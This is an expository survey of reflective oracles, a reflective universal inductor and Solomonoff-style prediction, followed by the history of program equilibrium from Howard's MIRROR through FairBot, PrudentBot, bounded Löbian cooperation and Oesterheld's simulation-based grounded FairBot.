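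Agents that have to consider a broad class of universes need an oracle, because otherwise a universe that contains such agents would fall outside the class, as happens with AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, which they call "a landmark mathematical construction", and their proofs are small variations on those of Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues. The second uses their own oracle, which gives access to what they call a reflective universal inductor.

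The reflective universal inductor is a single forecast that averages over all universes, including those whose inhabitants consult the same forecast. An agent can ask whether the forecast gives the next bit of its history a probability above a given threshold. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability equals the threshold. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a consistent forecast exists, but they don't know whether there is only one.

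| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | Any program that uses the oracle | One forecast that averages over all such programs |
| Programs that may run forever | The oracle assigns the missing probability to either output | The missing probability does not count |
| Agents' initial beliefs | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per action | Unlimited | Limited |
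| Planning | Over an unlimited future | Approximate, over a limited number of steps |

The second row shows one reason for the new design. The machine in the earlier example outputs 1 in 40% of runs, outputs 0 in 20% and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with any probability from 40% to 80%. A forecast that averages over all machines then includes many such arbitrary contributions, which are unrelated to the simplicity of the hypotheses. The new oracle leaves them out. Meulemans and colleagues admit that this is a minor advantage when the real environment is computable, because forecasts made with a reflective oracle still become accurate.

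They also wanted a closer match to practical machine learning. A neural network trained on records of interacting agents predicts what they will do without simulating them, so it avoids an endless loop of mutual prediction. The reflective universal inductor is an idealised version of such a network. A shared predictor is more plausible for AI systems than for people, since many AI systems may run on copies of the same network. But the new oracle requires even more agreement among the agents than the original, because they must also start with the same beliefs.

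The new oracle supports only weaker planning. Even calculating the exact value of a plan with a fixed number of steps can take infinitely many questions to the oracle. The agents therefore approximate, looking further ahead and calculating more accurately as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

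This guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be badly wrong. Treating its own actions as evidence can make this worse, because the agent may believe that merely departing from its routine would show that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never test that belief. Thompson sampling solves a similar problem in the 2016 theorem, but Meulemans and colleagues leave its use in their framework to future research. Their convergence theorem also doesn't guarantee that similar agents will end up cooperating.

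This paper is the strongest evidence so far that people outside MIRI's circle find reflective oracles useful. Most of its thirteen authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and some of those also hold posts at universities such as McGill and ETH Zürich. The lead authors, Alexander Meulemans and Rajai Nasser, have no evident connection to MIRI. They say they want AI agents that can cooperate with people and with each other, or represent people in negotiations, which is a goal of mainstream AI research. The paper is not fully independent of MIRI's circle, because Hutter is also an author and the idea of an agent embedded in its environment comes from work by Demski and Garrabrant at MIRI. The new users are AI researchers, so the paper is little evidence of how useful reflective oracles are to economists.

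### Learning part of a pattern

Suppose a sequence of bits comes in matching pairs, as in 00 11 11 00 11, so each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. No program can compute the odd-numbered bits. A good predictor can never forecast those, but it should learn to forecast the even-numbered ones. The usual guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that a program generates the whole sequence.

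Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that someone who chooses the odd bits based on the forecasts of Solomonoff's original predictor can keep it from learning the rule. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below a fixed number less than 1.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor built with a reflective oracle always learns the rule that each even bit repeats the bit before it. The predictor averages over all hypotheses that machines can compute with the oracle, giving simpler ones more weight. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts on odd bits but predicts with certainty that each even bit will repeat the previous one.

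The comparison hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor averages over, because a machine with the oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any accuracy. The predictor therefore gives it some fixed weight. If describing it takes 20 bits, for example, the weight is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The predictor must then assign whatever sequence occurs at least a millionth of the probability that the comparison hypothesis assigns it. The two agree on every odd bit, so the difference comes only from the even bits. This gives the inequality

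product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits ≥ 2^(−20),

which holds no matter how long the sequence continues. If the predictor gave each correct even bit a probability of only 90%, the product would fall below this limit after 132 pairs. Its probabilities for the even bits must therefore approach 1.

The argument fails for Solomonoff's original predictor because an ordinary program cannot calculate the predictor's forecasts to a chosen accuracy, so a hypothesis that copies those forecasts can fall outside the class of hypotheses it considers. A reflective oracle avoids this problem, but an ordinary oracle, such as a halting oracle, does not. An ordinary oracle makes the old forecasts computable but also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class is not computable even with that oracle.

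Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only limit the probability of the next bit, such as "after a 0, the chance of a 1 is between 60% and 70%". If a program can compute the limits, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1, whatever process generates the rest of the sequence. The theorem also bounds the total error. For example, if describing the rule takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 700. One application is a program that learns to label pictures correctly even when an adversary chooses them, because it doesn't need to predict which picture will come next.

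Learning definite rules, like the one about repeated bits, doesn't require a reflective oracle. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's predictor learns them if one rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. They left open whether the rescaled predictor also learns rules that give only probabilities. Kusum answers this question for the reflective predictor, but it remains open for the rescaled one.

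The paper also connects reflective oracles with logical induction. For a logical inductor, the guarantee that the average error converges to zero depends on outcomes reaching the market quickly enough. Kusum proves convergence for the reflective predictor on every sequence, as long as enough forecasts fall in a given range, because the predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next. The proof resembles the arguments about traders in logical induction. If the forecasts near 80% were persistently too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over the predictor. This is impossible because the hypothesis has a fixed weight in the predictor's average.

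In a further theorem, Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts can be used to recover every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after certain openings, each a run of 1s followed by a single 0. Any sequence begins with at most one such opening, so storing the probabilities there hardly affects the quality of prediction. It is not known whether the original predictor already has this property.

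Kusum's question comes from the theory of prediction, and the paper does not mention danger from AI. But Kusum did the work as a fellow of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, with Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar as mentors. So although the paper shows that reflective oracles can solve a problem unrelated to safety or games, it does not show that someone outside AI safety sought them out.

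This work mostly uses methods from computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what machines can and cannot compute. Wyeth and colleagues leave open another problem that would suit specialists in that field. Some probability distributions are available to machines whichever reflective oracle they use. These include every distribution that an ordinary program can calculate to any accuracy, but nobody has yet determined whether they include any others. It is unclear whether any computability theorists or economists have taken up reflective oracles on their own initiative.

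## How programs can cooperate by proof

Two FairBots cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because each can prove that the other will, whereas two agents that share a reflective oracle both defect. For about thirty years before the paper on FairBot, game theorists had studied programs that read each other's code, and they already knew how to make such programs cooperate.

### Programs that recognise their copies

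In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. According to this argument, two fully rational players in the same position will choose alike, as exact copies do, so both should cooperate. Decision theorists still dispute it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided the dispute by replacing the people with computer programs that each receive the other's code before moving. He credited the idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with code numbers written on their foreheads.

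Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so Howard's program, MIRROR, makes no prediction and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. He imagined a tournament with five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. Each MIRROR earns 13 points and each defector earns 9.

MIRROR needs a description of its own text, and Howard used quotation marks to provide one without making the text infinitely long. The program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text is the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard printed a 37-line BASIC program that does this. Just before publication, he learned that R. Preston McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

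Howard also saw that adding a few spaces to one line of his program, and changing the quoted copy to match, produces a program that cooperates only with its own copies and defects against the original. He suggested comparing only the subroutines that the programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rest of the code could then differ, but the subroutines would still have to match exactly.

Another of his suggestions was closer to FairBot. A program on a fast computer could work out what a slower opponent will do and then do the same, so the slower program does best to cooperate. This works only if one program is faster, because two equally fast programs would again simulate each other forever.

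### From one game to all games

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) showed that programs like MIRROR can support many outcomes besides cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any two-player game, they can support any pair of mixed strategies that gives each player a higher payoff than the opponent could hold them to. Each player submits a program that plays the agreed strategy if the other program has the expected text, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the opponent most. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, so every program was sure to finish. Ariel Rubinstein had published a similar folk theorem in 1998.

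In Tennenholtz's theorem the two programs randomise independently, which rules out some good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If the players toss a coin to decide who fights, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so they cannot both average more than about 3.1.

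A joint lottery removes this limit. Suppose each player submits a program that contains a random bit. If the bits match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Neither player can change the odds by choosing their bit, because the other player's bit is random. Kalai and colleagues showed that, with such lotteries, players can reach every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to. Their theorem covers any "commitment device" that selects an action after seeing the opponent's device, such as a contract or a lawyer. Each player also remains free to make no commitment and play the original game.

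*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows programs with loops and multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for each step of computation. A program that never finishes earns nothing. If each step reduces the payoff by one part in a trillion, a billion steps reduce it by about 0.1%. When Fortnow's equilibrium program meets an unexpected program, it simulates that program and picks the most damaging reply to its move. In Matching Pennies it would therefore beat a deviating program every time, whereas a player who cannot read the opponent's program wins only half the time. Harsher punishment makes more outcomes stable. Fortnow even found an equilibrium for a game with no Nash equilibrium, in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins $100. His programs both name 1 and split the money, and they respond to any other program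 by naming a number one higher than that program's number.

Economists reached similar results with contracts. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies games in which each player's contract makes their action depend on the other players' contracts. A folk theorem holds if no player has private information. If some do, the contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central planner could.

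Peters and Szentes (2009), in the working paper of the same title, start from tax treaties. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement, which seems to mean an agreement that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal agreement, and so on. Peters and Szentes make the definition exact with Gödel's method of giving every text a code number. They write a template with a blank x:

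cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text you get by decoding x and writing x in its blank; otherwise defect.

They then fill the blank with the template's own number. Decoding that number gives back the template, and filling the template's blank with the same number gives the finished contract. The contract therefore cooperates exactly when the other contract's number equals its own. It works the same way as MIRROR, but it is written in a language that can also express contracts no computer could carry out.

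### Why they compared texts

Promises that depend on the other player's action, rather than on the text of their program, can have no consistent outcome or more than one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. No outcome is consistent if one player commits to matching and the other commits to doing the opposite.

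Kalai and colleagues therefore required each device to respond to the opponent's choice of device, so that every pair of devices determines one outcome. Peters and Szentes objected for the same reason to contracts that respond to actions, and concluded that such contracts generally make no sense.

This solution is fragile, as Howard had noticed. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two versions of such a program, one in C++ and one in Python, would defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance which ones to include.

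Some researchers had tried to design programs that cooperate with a wider range of partners. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program to also recognise programs related to it in a specified way. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) let strategies depend on the opponent's output and looked for pairs of actions consistent with both strategies. Barasz and colleagues observe that there are often several such pairs or none, so this approach doesn't give each program a definite way to act.

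### FairBot against FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that neither could find a proof, since each one's action depends on the other's, and that both would therefore defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

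Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". Write □A for "Peano arithmetic proves A". The argument has five steps, each of which can be carried out inside Peano arithmetic:

1. If □A, then B, and if □B, then A. This is how the programs work: each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. So if □A and □B, then A and B.
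3. If □(A and B), then □A and □B, because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, A and B.

Step 4 has the form "if P is provable, then P", where P is "both programs cooperate". Löb's theorem turns a proof of this conditional into a proof of P. Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

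The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same code. They can even rely on different axioms, as long as both sets include Peano arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent and another that assumes it is inconsistent. These two still cooperate, because the proof uses neither assumption.

The argument also shows why the programs don't both defect. Each defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If each instead cooperated by default and defected only if it found a proof that the other would defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would prove that both defect.

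Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. If the axioms are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A replacement program can therefore earn at most 2 against FairBot, which is what another FairBot earns.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. It easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things that behave like CooperateBot are not partners. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus "could" have mutated to make its host much sicker, and did not. On a suitable table of payoffs the virus has cooperated, but nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by spreading it.

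PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another copy of PrudentBot pass both tests. The table shows the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
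|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If PrudentBot used only Peano arithmetic for both tests, it could never confirm that FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and it would defect against both.

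Peano arithmetic proves that PA+1 contains the proof needed for the second test. It therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PrudentBot finds a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. Each program then cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other does, as with two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues prove that the extra test, or some other test involving a third program, is necessary. If a program considers only what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the program cannot distinguish between them and must cooperate with both.

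### Settling a match by calculation

Oesterheld (2022) remarks in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a FairBot with an unlimited search is not strictly a computer program, because no program can decide in general what Peano arithmetic proves. Even so, a short calculation determines the outcomes of matches between FairBot, PrudentBot and many similar agents.

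The calculation uses provability logic, a simple formal language that adds □ to the words "and", "or", "not" and "if". Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose action follows from a formula in this language. The formula may mention only what is provable about the opponent's actions towards the agent and towards certain simpler modal agents. For example, FairBot's formula is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot).

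To find the outcome of a match, one works out the agents' actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there, as it would if the axioms were inconsistent. The table gives the first agent's action in four matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All higher levels |
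|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where anything counts as provable. At level 1, its action depends on what DefectBot does at level 0, which is defect, so FairBot defects from then on. Two FairBots also cooperate at level 0 because anything counts as provable there, and they cooperate at every later level because each cooperated at all the earlier ones. PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot because its second test assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is false at level 0.

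The agents' actions always stop changing at some level, and these final actions are what the agents really do if the axioms are true. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that uses this kind of calculation to check the paper's results.

This also explains how FairBot avoids the problem of the two shops. Every □ refers only to lower levels, so one can fill in the table from left to right without making any choices. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that any two modal agents' formulas have exactly one joint solution. That solution depends only on the formulas, so spaces, comments and programming languages make no difference. MIRROR is not a modal agent because it treats two programs differently even when they provably always act alike.

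No modal agent does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot gets 1. They also describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots, and state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach cooperation with those far enough along the series. They think PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one might expect to meet, but they found no precise sense in which it is optimal.

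### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search forever. Critch considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is too small for any useful proof, two such programs defect against each other. It isn't obvious that a larger k helps. Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, and the proof may get longer as k grows, so it might always be slightly too long for the programs to find.

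The usual proof of Löb's theorem shows where proof length matters. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". Gödel's methods provide a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Now suppose S has a proof. One can check that proof step by step, so Peano arithmetic also proves that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, so P holds by the original assumption. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is what S states. So S is provable, and therefore P is too.

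With a length limit, each of these steps uses up characters. Two costs matter most:

- A proof about a particular limit k has to write k down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. For a limit of a million, this is only 20 digits.
- Proving that a proof exists usually takes more characters than the proof itself. Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the length of a proof that some statement has a proof of at most n characters.

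Critch's theorem concerns a statement P(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose one can prove, for all k at once, that P(k) holds whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then P(k) is provable for every k above some threshold, provided that

f(k) grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c.

Critch estimates that in a well-designed proof system E(n) is at most proportional to n. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k itself, which grows far faster. Two FairBots with the same limit therefore cooperate once the limit is large enough, though the theorem doesn't give a value for how large it must be.

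Programs with different limits raise a further difficulty, because a program with a very large limit has longer code, and proofs about it are longer too. Critch therefore lets each program search further when its opponent's code is longer. If E(n) is proportional to n, for example, an extra allowance of more than six times the square of the length of the opponent's code is enough. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that means more than six million characters. Any two programs that follow this rule and cooperate whenever they find the required proof will cooperate with each other if both their limits are high enough, even if they are not FairBots and have nothing else in common.

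The theorem limits the length of proofs, but finding one can still take an enormous amount of time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, so a FairBot that tries them all would never finish in practice. Critch showed that FairBots can be real programs that always halt, but a useful one would need a much better way to search for proofs.

Barasz and colleagues had already written that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, and that all the results in their own paper would carry over with the right bounds. Critch treated the question as open and proved the result for programs like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues' confidence was partly premature, since in 2022 Oesterheld could still point to open problems about PrudentBot with bounded proofs.

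### What was new to game theory

By 2014, the idea that programs could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other was thirty years old, as was the use of self-reference to do so. Peters and Szentes had brought Gödel's coding into economics. The failure to find a best program was also familiar, because Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 had proved related impossibility results for games between Turing machines.

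The older theorems also cover more games. FairBot and PrudentBot were designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can see which outcome to aim for. In a game with several good outcomes, similar programs would have to settle on one. Barasz and colleagues left this problem open, along with the problem of dividing a prize among three players. Oesterheld notes that none of the robust approaches, including those that simulate the opponent instead of searching for proofs, is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

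The new contribution was a way for programs to respond to each other's actions without ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues and Peters and Szentes had ruled out such responses for good reason, since "I will cooperate if you do" has two consistent outcomes when both players adopt it. Replacing "if you do" with "if I can prove that you do" leaves only one outcome, which is cooperation by Löb's theorem. This removes the need for matching texts, which every folk theorem from Tennenholtz to Fortnow had relied on in some form. Using provability logic, an established branch of mathematics, to calculate how programs will play was also new.

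Critch also challenges the usual argument for defection, that a player gains by defecting because its choice cannot affect the other player's. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, neither printout affects the other. Yet no program can gain by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would have defected too. Howard's MIRROR illustrates the same point, but only for exact copies, so one can object that a single player is in effect playing against itself. That objection is much weaker for FairBot, because the two programs can have different authors, different code and even conflicting axioms.

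## Later game theory and experiments on cooperation between programs

The simplest way to find out what another program will do is to run it, but two programs that run each other never finish. Howard had proposed a solution that works only if one program is faster than the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) uses randomness instead. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

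### Cooperation by simulation

Suppose two grounded FairBots play each other with ε = 0.1. Each program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. The simulated program follows the same rule, so the simulations form a chain that ends when a program cooperates at once. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of ten program runs, and only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50 runs. Every earlier program copies the last one's move, so both players cooperate.

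Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, with the end of the chain in place of the first round of a repeated game.

Now suppose the opponent cooperates with some probability p. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. With the payoffs of 0 to 3 used earlier,

opponent's average payoff = 1 + 2(0.1 + 0.9p) − p = 1.2 + 0.8p.

The opponent therefore does best to cooperate every time and earn 2, while constant defection earns 1.2. It cannot cooperate only in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real game. Defection earns 1 + 2ε in general, so two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2. In his 2022 note on different kinds of program, Oesterheld uses payoffs that make cooperation more attractive, which raise the limit to 2/3.

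Unlike FairBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 10% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.9 instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. With ε = 0.01, the program cooperates with a defector only 1% of the time, but a chain averages 100 runs.

| | FairBot with limited proofs | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
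| Use of the opponent's code | Searches for a proof about it | Runs it |
| Main requirement | A proof system that can describe the opponent | Random numbers |
| Opponent is a large neural network | A proof may be impossible to find | Simulation still works |
| Opponent never finishes running | The search still ends | The simulation may never end |
| Work needed against a copy | Possibly every text up to the limit | About 1/ε program runs |
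| Opponent always defects | Always defects | Cooperates with probability ε |

Cooper and colleagues chose simulation because it is easy to implement and doesn't require the opponent's code to be easy to interpret. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, treats proof and simulation as the two standard approaches. It explains that it uses simulation because proving things about arbitrary programs is "certainly out of my skill set".

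According to the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, MIRI's research on idealised agents also shifted within about a year from proof-based agents to logical inductors and reflective oracles. This partly removed the Löbian obstacle, but also the means by which FairBots cooperate. The post describes a possible replacement, NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability it expects from its opponent. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because with ε = 0.1 an opponent can defect 10% of the time and NicerBot will still always cooperate, giving the opponent an average payoff of 2.1. Against a grounded FairBot, the same opponent averages only 1.92, so it gains nothing by defecting occasionally.

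Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, had described a version of NicerBot that cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise matches the opponent's probability of cooperating, which it learns from an oracle. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* cites her description. His program follows the same rule but simulates the opponent, so it needs no oracle. The paper also cites Critch's work on bounded proofs, but a grounded FairBot cooperates with its copy without relying on Löb's theorem.

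The 2018 paper treats a problem in game theory, but Oesterheld, who wrote it, has clear ties to AI safety. He is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) introduces him as an AI safety researcher who focuses on interactions among several agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, hosts the paper on its website.

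### Surprises in the proof method

Critch continued to work with proofs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue that researchers should learn to predict single matches between programs that read each other's code before asking which programs their designers would choose in equilibrium. That question makes little sense if the designers cannot foresee what the programs will do.

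In several talks, a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty had around five minutes to discuss what a FairBot with a limited proof search does against its copy. About 95% wrongly expected the search to run out and the program to defect. Their most common argument was that FairBot would have to prove that its copy proves that FairBot proves something, and so on, which would make the proof infinitely long. The actual proof that the programs cooperate avoids this by using a sentence that refers to itself.

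The paper compares FairBot with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). CUPOD searches up to a length limit for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

By Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, two CUPODs with large limits on proof length both defect, just as two FairBots both cooperate. This happens even though CUPOD seems kinder than FairBot. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas FairBot is only guaranteed not to cooperate with a program that defects against it.

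CIMCIC, short for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent", has a weaker condition than FairBot, since it only needs to prove that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. The bounded theorem shows that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and that a CIMCIC and a FairBot do as well. The results also hold with some randomness. Suppose two programs each look for a proof that the other cooperates with a probability of at least 95%, and each cooperates with that probability itself if it finds one. Both then cooperate in at least 90% of matches.

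Critch and his co-authors apply these results to human institutions. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. But two organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to predict defection could start to defect once they become transparent. The comparison is loose, because organisations don't search for formal proofs. It would be closer if Löb's theorem had a proof that referred directly to itself, as the signed statement does. The first of the paper's ten open problems is whether such a proof exists.

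Another open problem is the match between FairBot and CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so that CUPOD, the more cooperative program, gets 0. Symmetry doesn't settle the question, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in one program's text gives the other program but leaves those words unchanged in the proof checker that both use. A solution would need to show that one program's proof search runs out and that the other program cannot prove this.

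Other problems concern how much of the original theory carries over to real programs. Nobody had shown that PrudentBot has a version with bounded proofs, or worked out a form of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. Such a logic would let the existing software for settling matches also report how long each program must search. The last problem adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation first and, if that failed, mutual defection. But its search for a proof of mutual defection would have to depend on the failure of its first search, and it is unclear how to apply the bounded theorem to that.

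Critch and colleagues also answer Oesterheld's objection that proof search takes too long. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the designers of each program expected the other, but a program with unfamiliar code may need a different proof. Critch and colleagues accept that a search must trade speed against flexibility. They conjecture that two FairBots with a well-designed search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and list a working demonstration as an open problem.

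They also argue that players in a one-shot game can reach a Nash equilibrium only if each learns what the other will do. Players who can learn this, they say, could often also reveal how they make decisions, and so reach better outcomes than a Nash equilibrium allows. The argument is most convincing for software and for institutions with written rules. In other cases, players can predict each other without knowing how they make decisions. Drivers, for example, know from convention which side of the road others will use.

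This paper is the clearest extension of Löbian cooperation, since its main theorems all depend on the bounded form of Löb's theorem. It comes from within the AI safety field. Critch had worked at MIRI, and all three authors list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which was founded for AI safety research. They present the work as preparation for a more automated economy and for decisions about how to govern AI.

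### Do the two kinds of program cooperate?

If one designer submits a FairBot and the other a grounded FairBot, each has a program meant to cooperate with a wide range of partners, but neither program was designed for the other. Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that they do cooperate. He assumes an unlimited proof search and argues as follows:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, because this is the proof it looks for.
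2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if it is provable that the grounded program cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the grounded program cooperates. FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The grounded program makes random choices, and the proof has to cover all of them, so Oesterheld treats them as an infinite string of bits that the program receives in advance. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. The proof in Peano arithmetic can then have separate cases for strings that begin this way and strings that don't.

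CIMCIC cooperates with the grounded program because the grounded program's code clearly shows that it cooperates if CIMCIC does, which is what CIMCIC needs to prove. This case is simpler because it doesn't require Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with a grounded FairBot. It cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, but a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time. The original PrudentBot would therefore defect, and the grounded FairBot would cooperate with it only 10% of the time. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a sufficiently high probability of defection against DefectBot. With a threshold of 80%, the grounded FairBot passes and both programs cooperate.

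With this change, any two of the four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot) form a cooperative equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself doesn't form one with any of the four. Oesterheld had offered simulation as an alternative to proof, but he later needed Löb's theorem to show that the two methods are compatible. A designer who thinks proof search is impractical can still use the theorem to predict how a simulating program will fare against one that searches for proofs.

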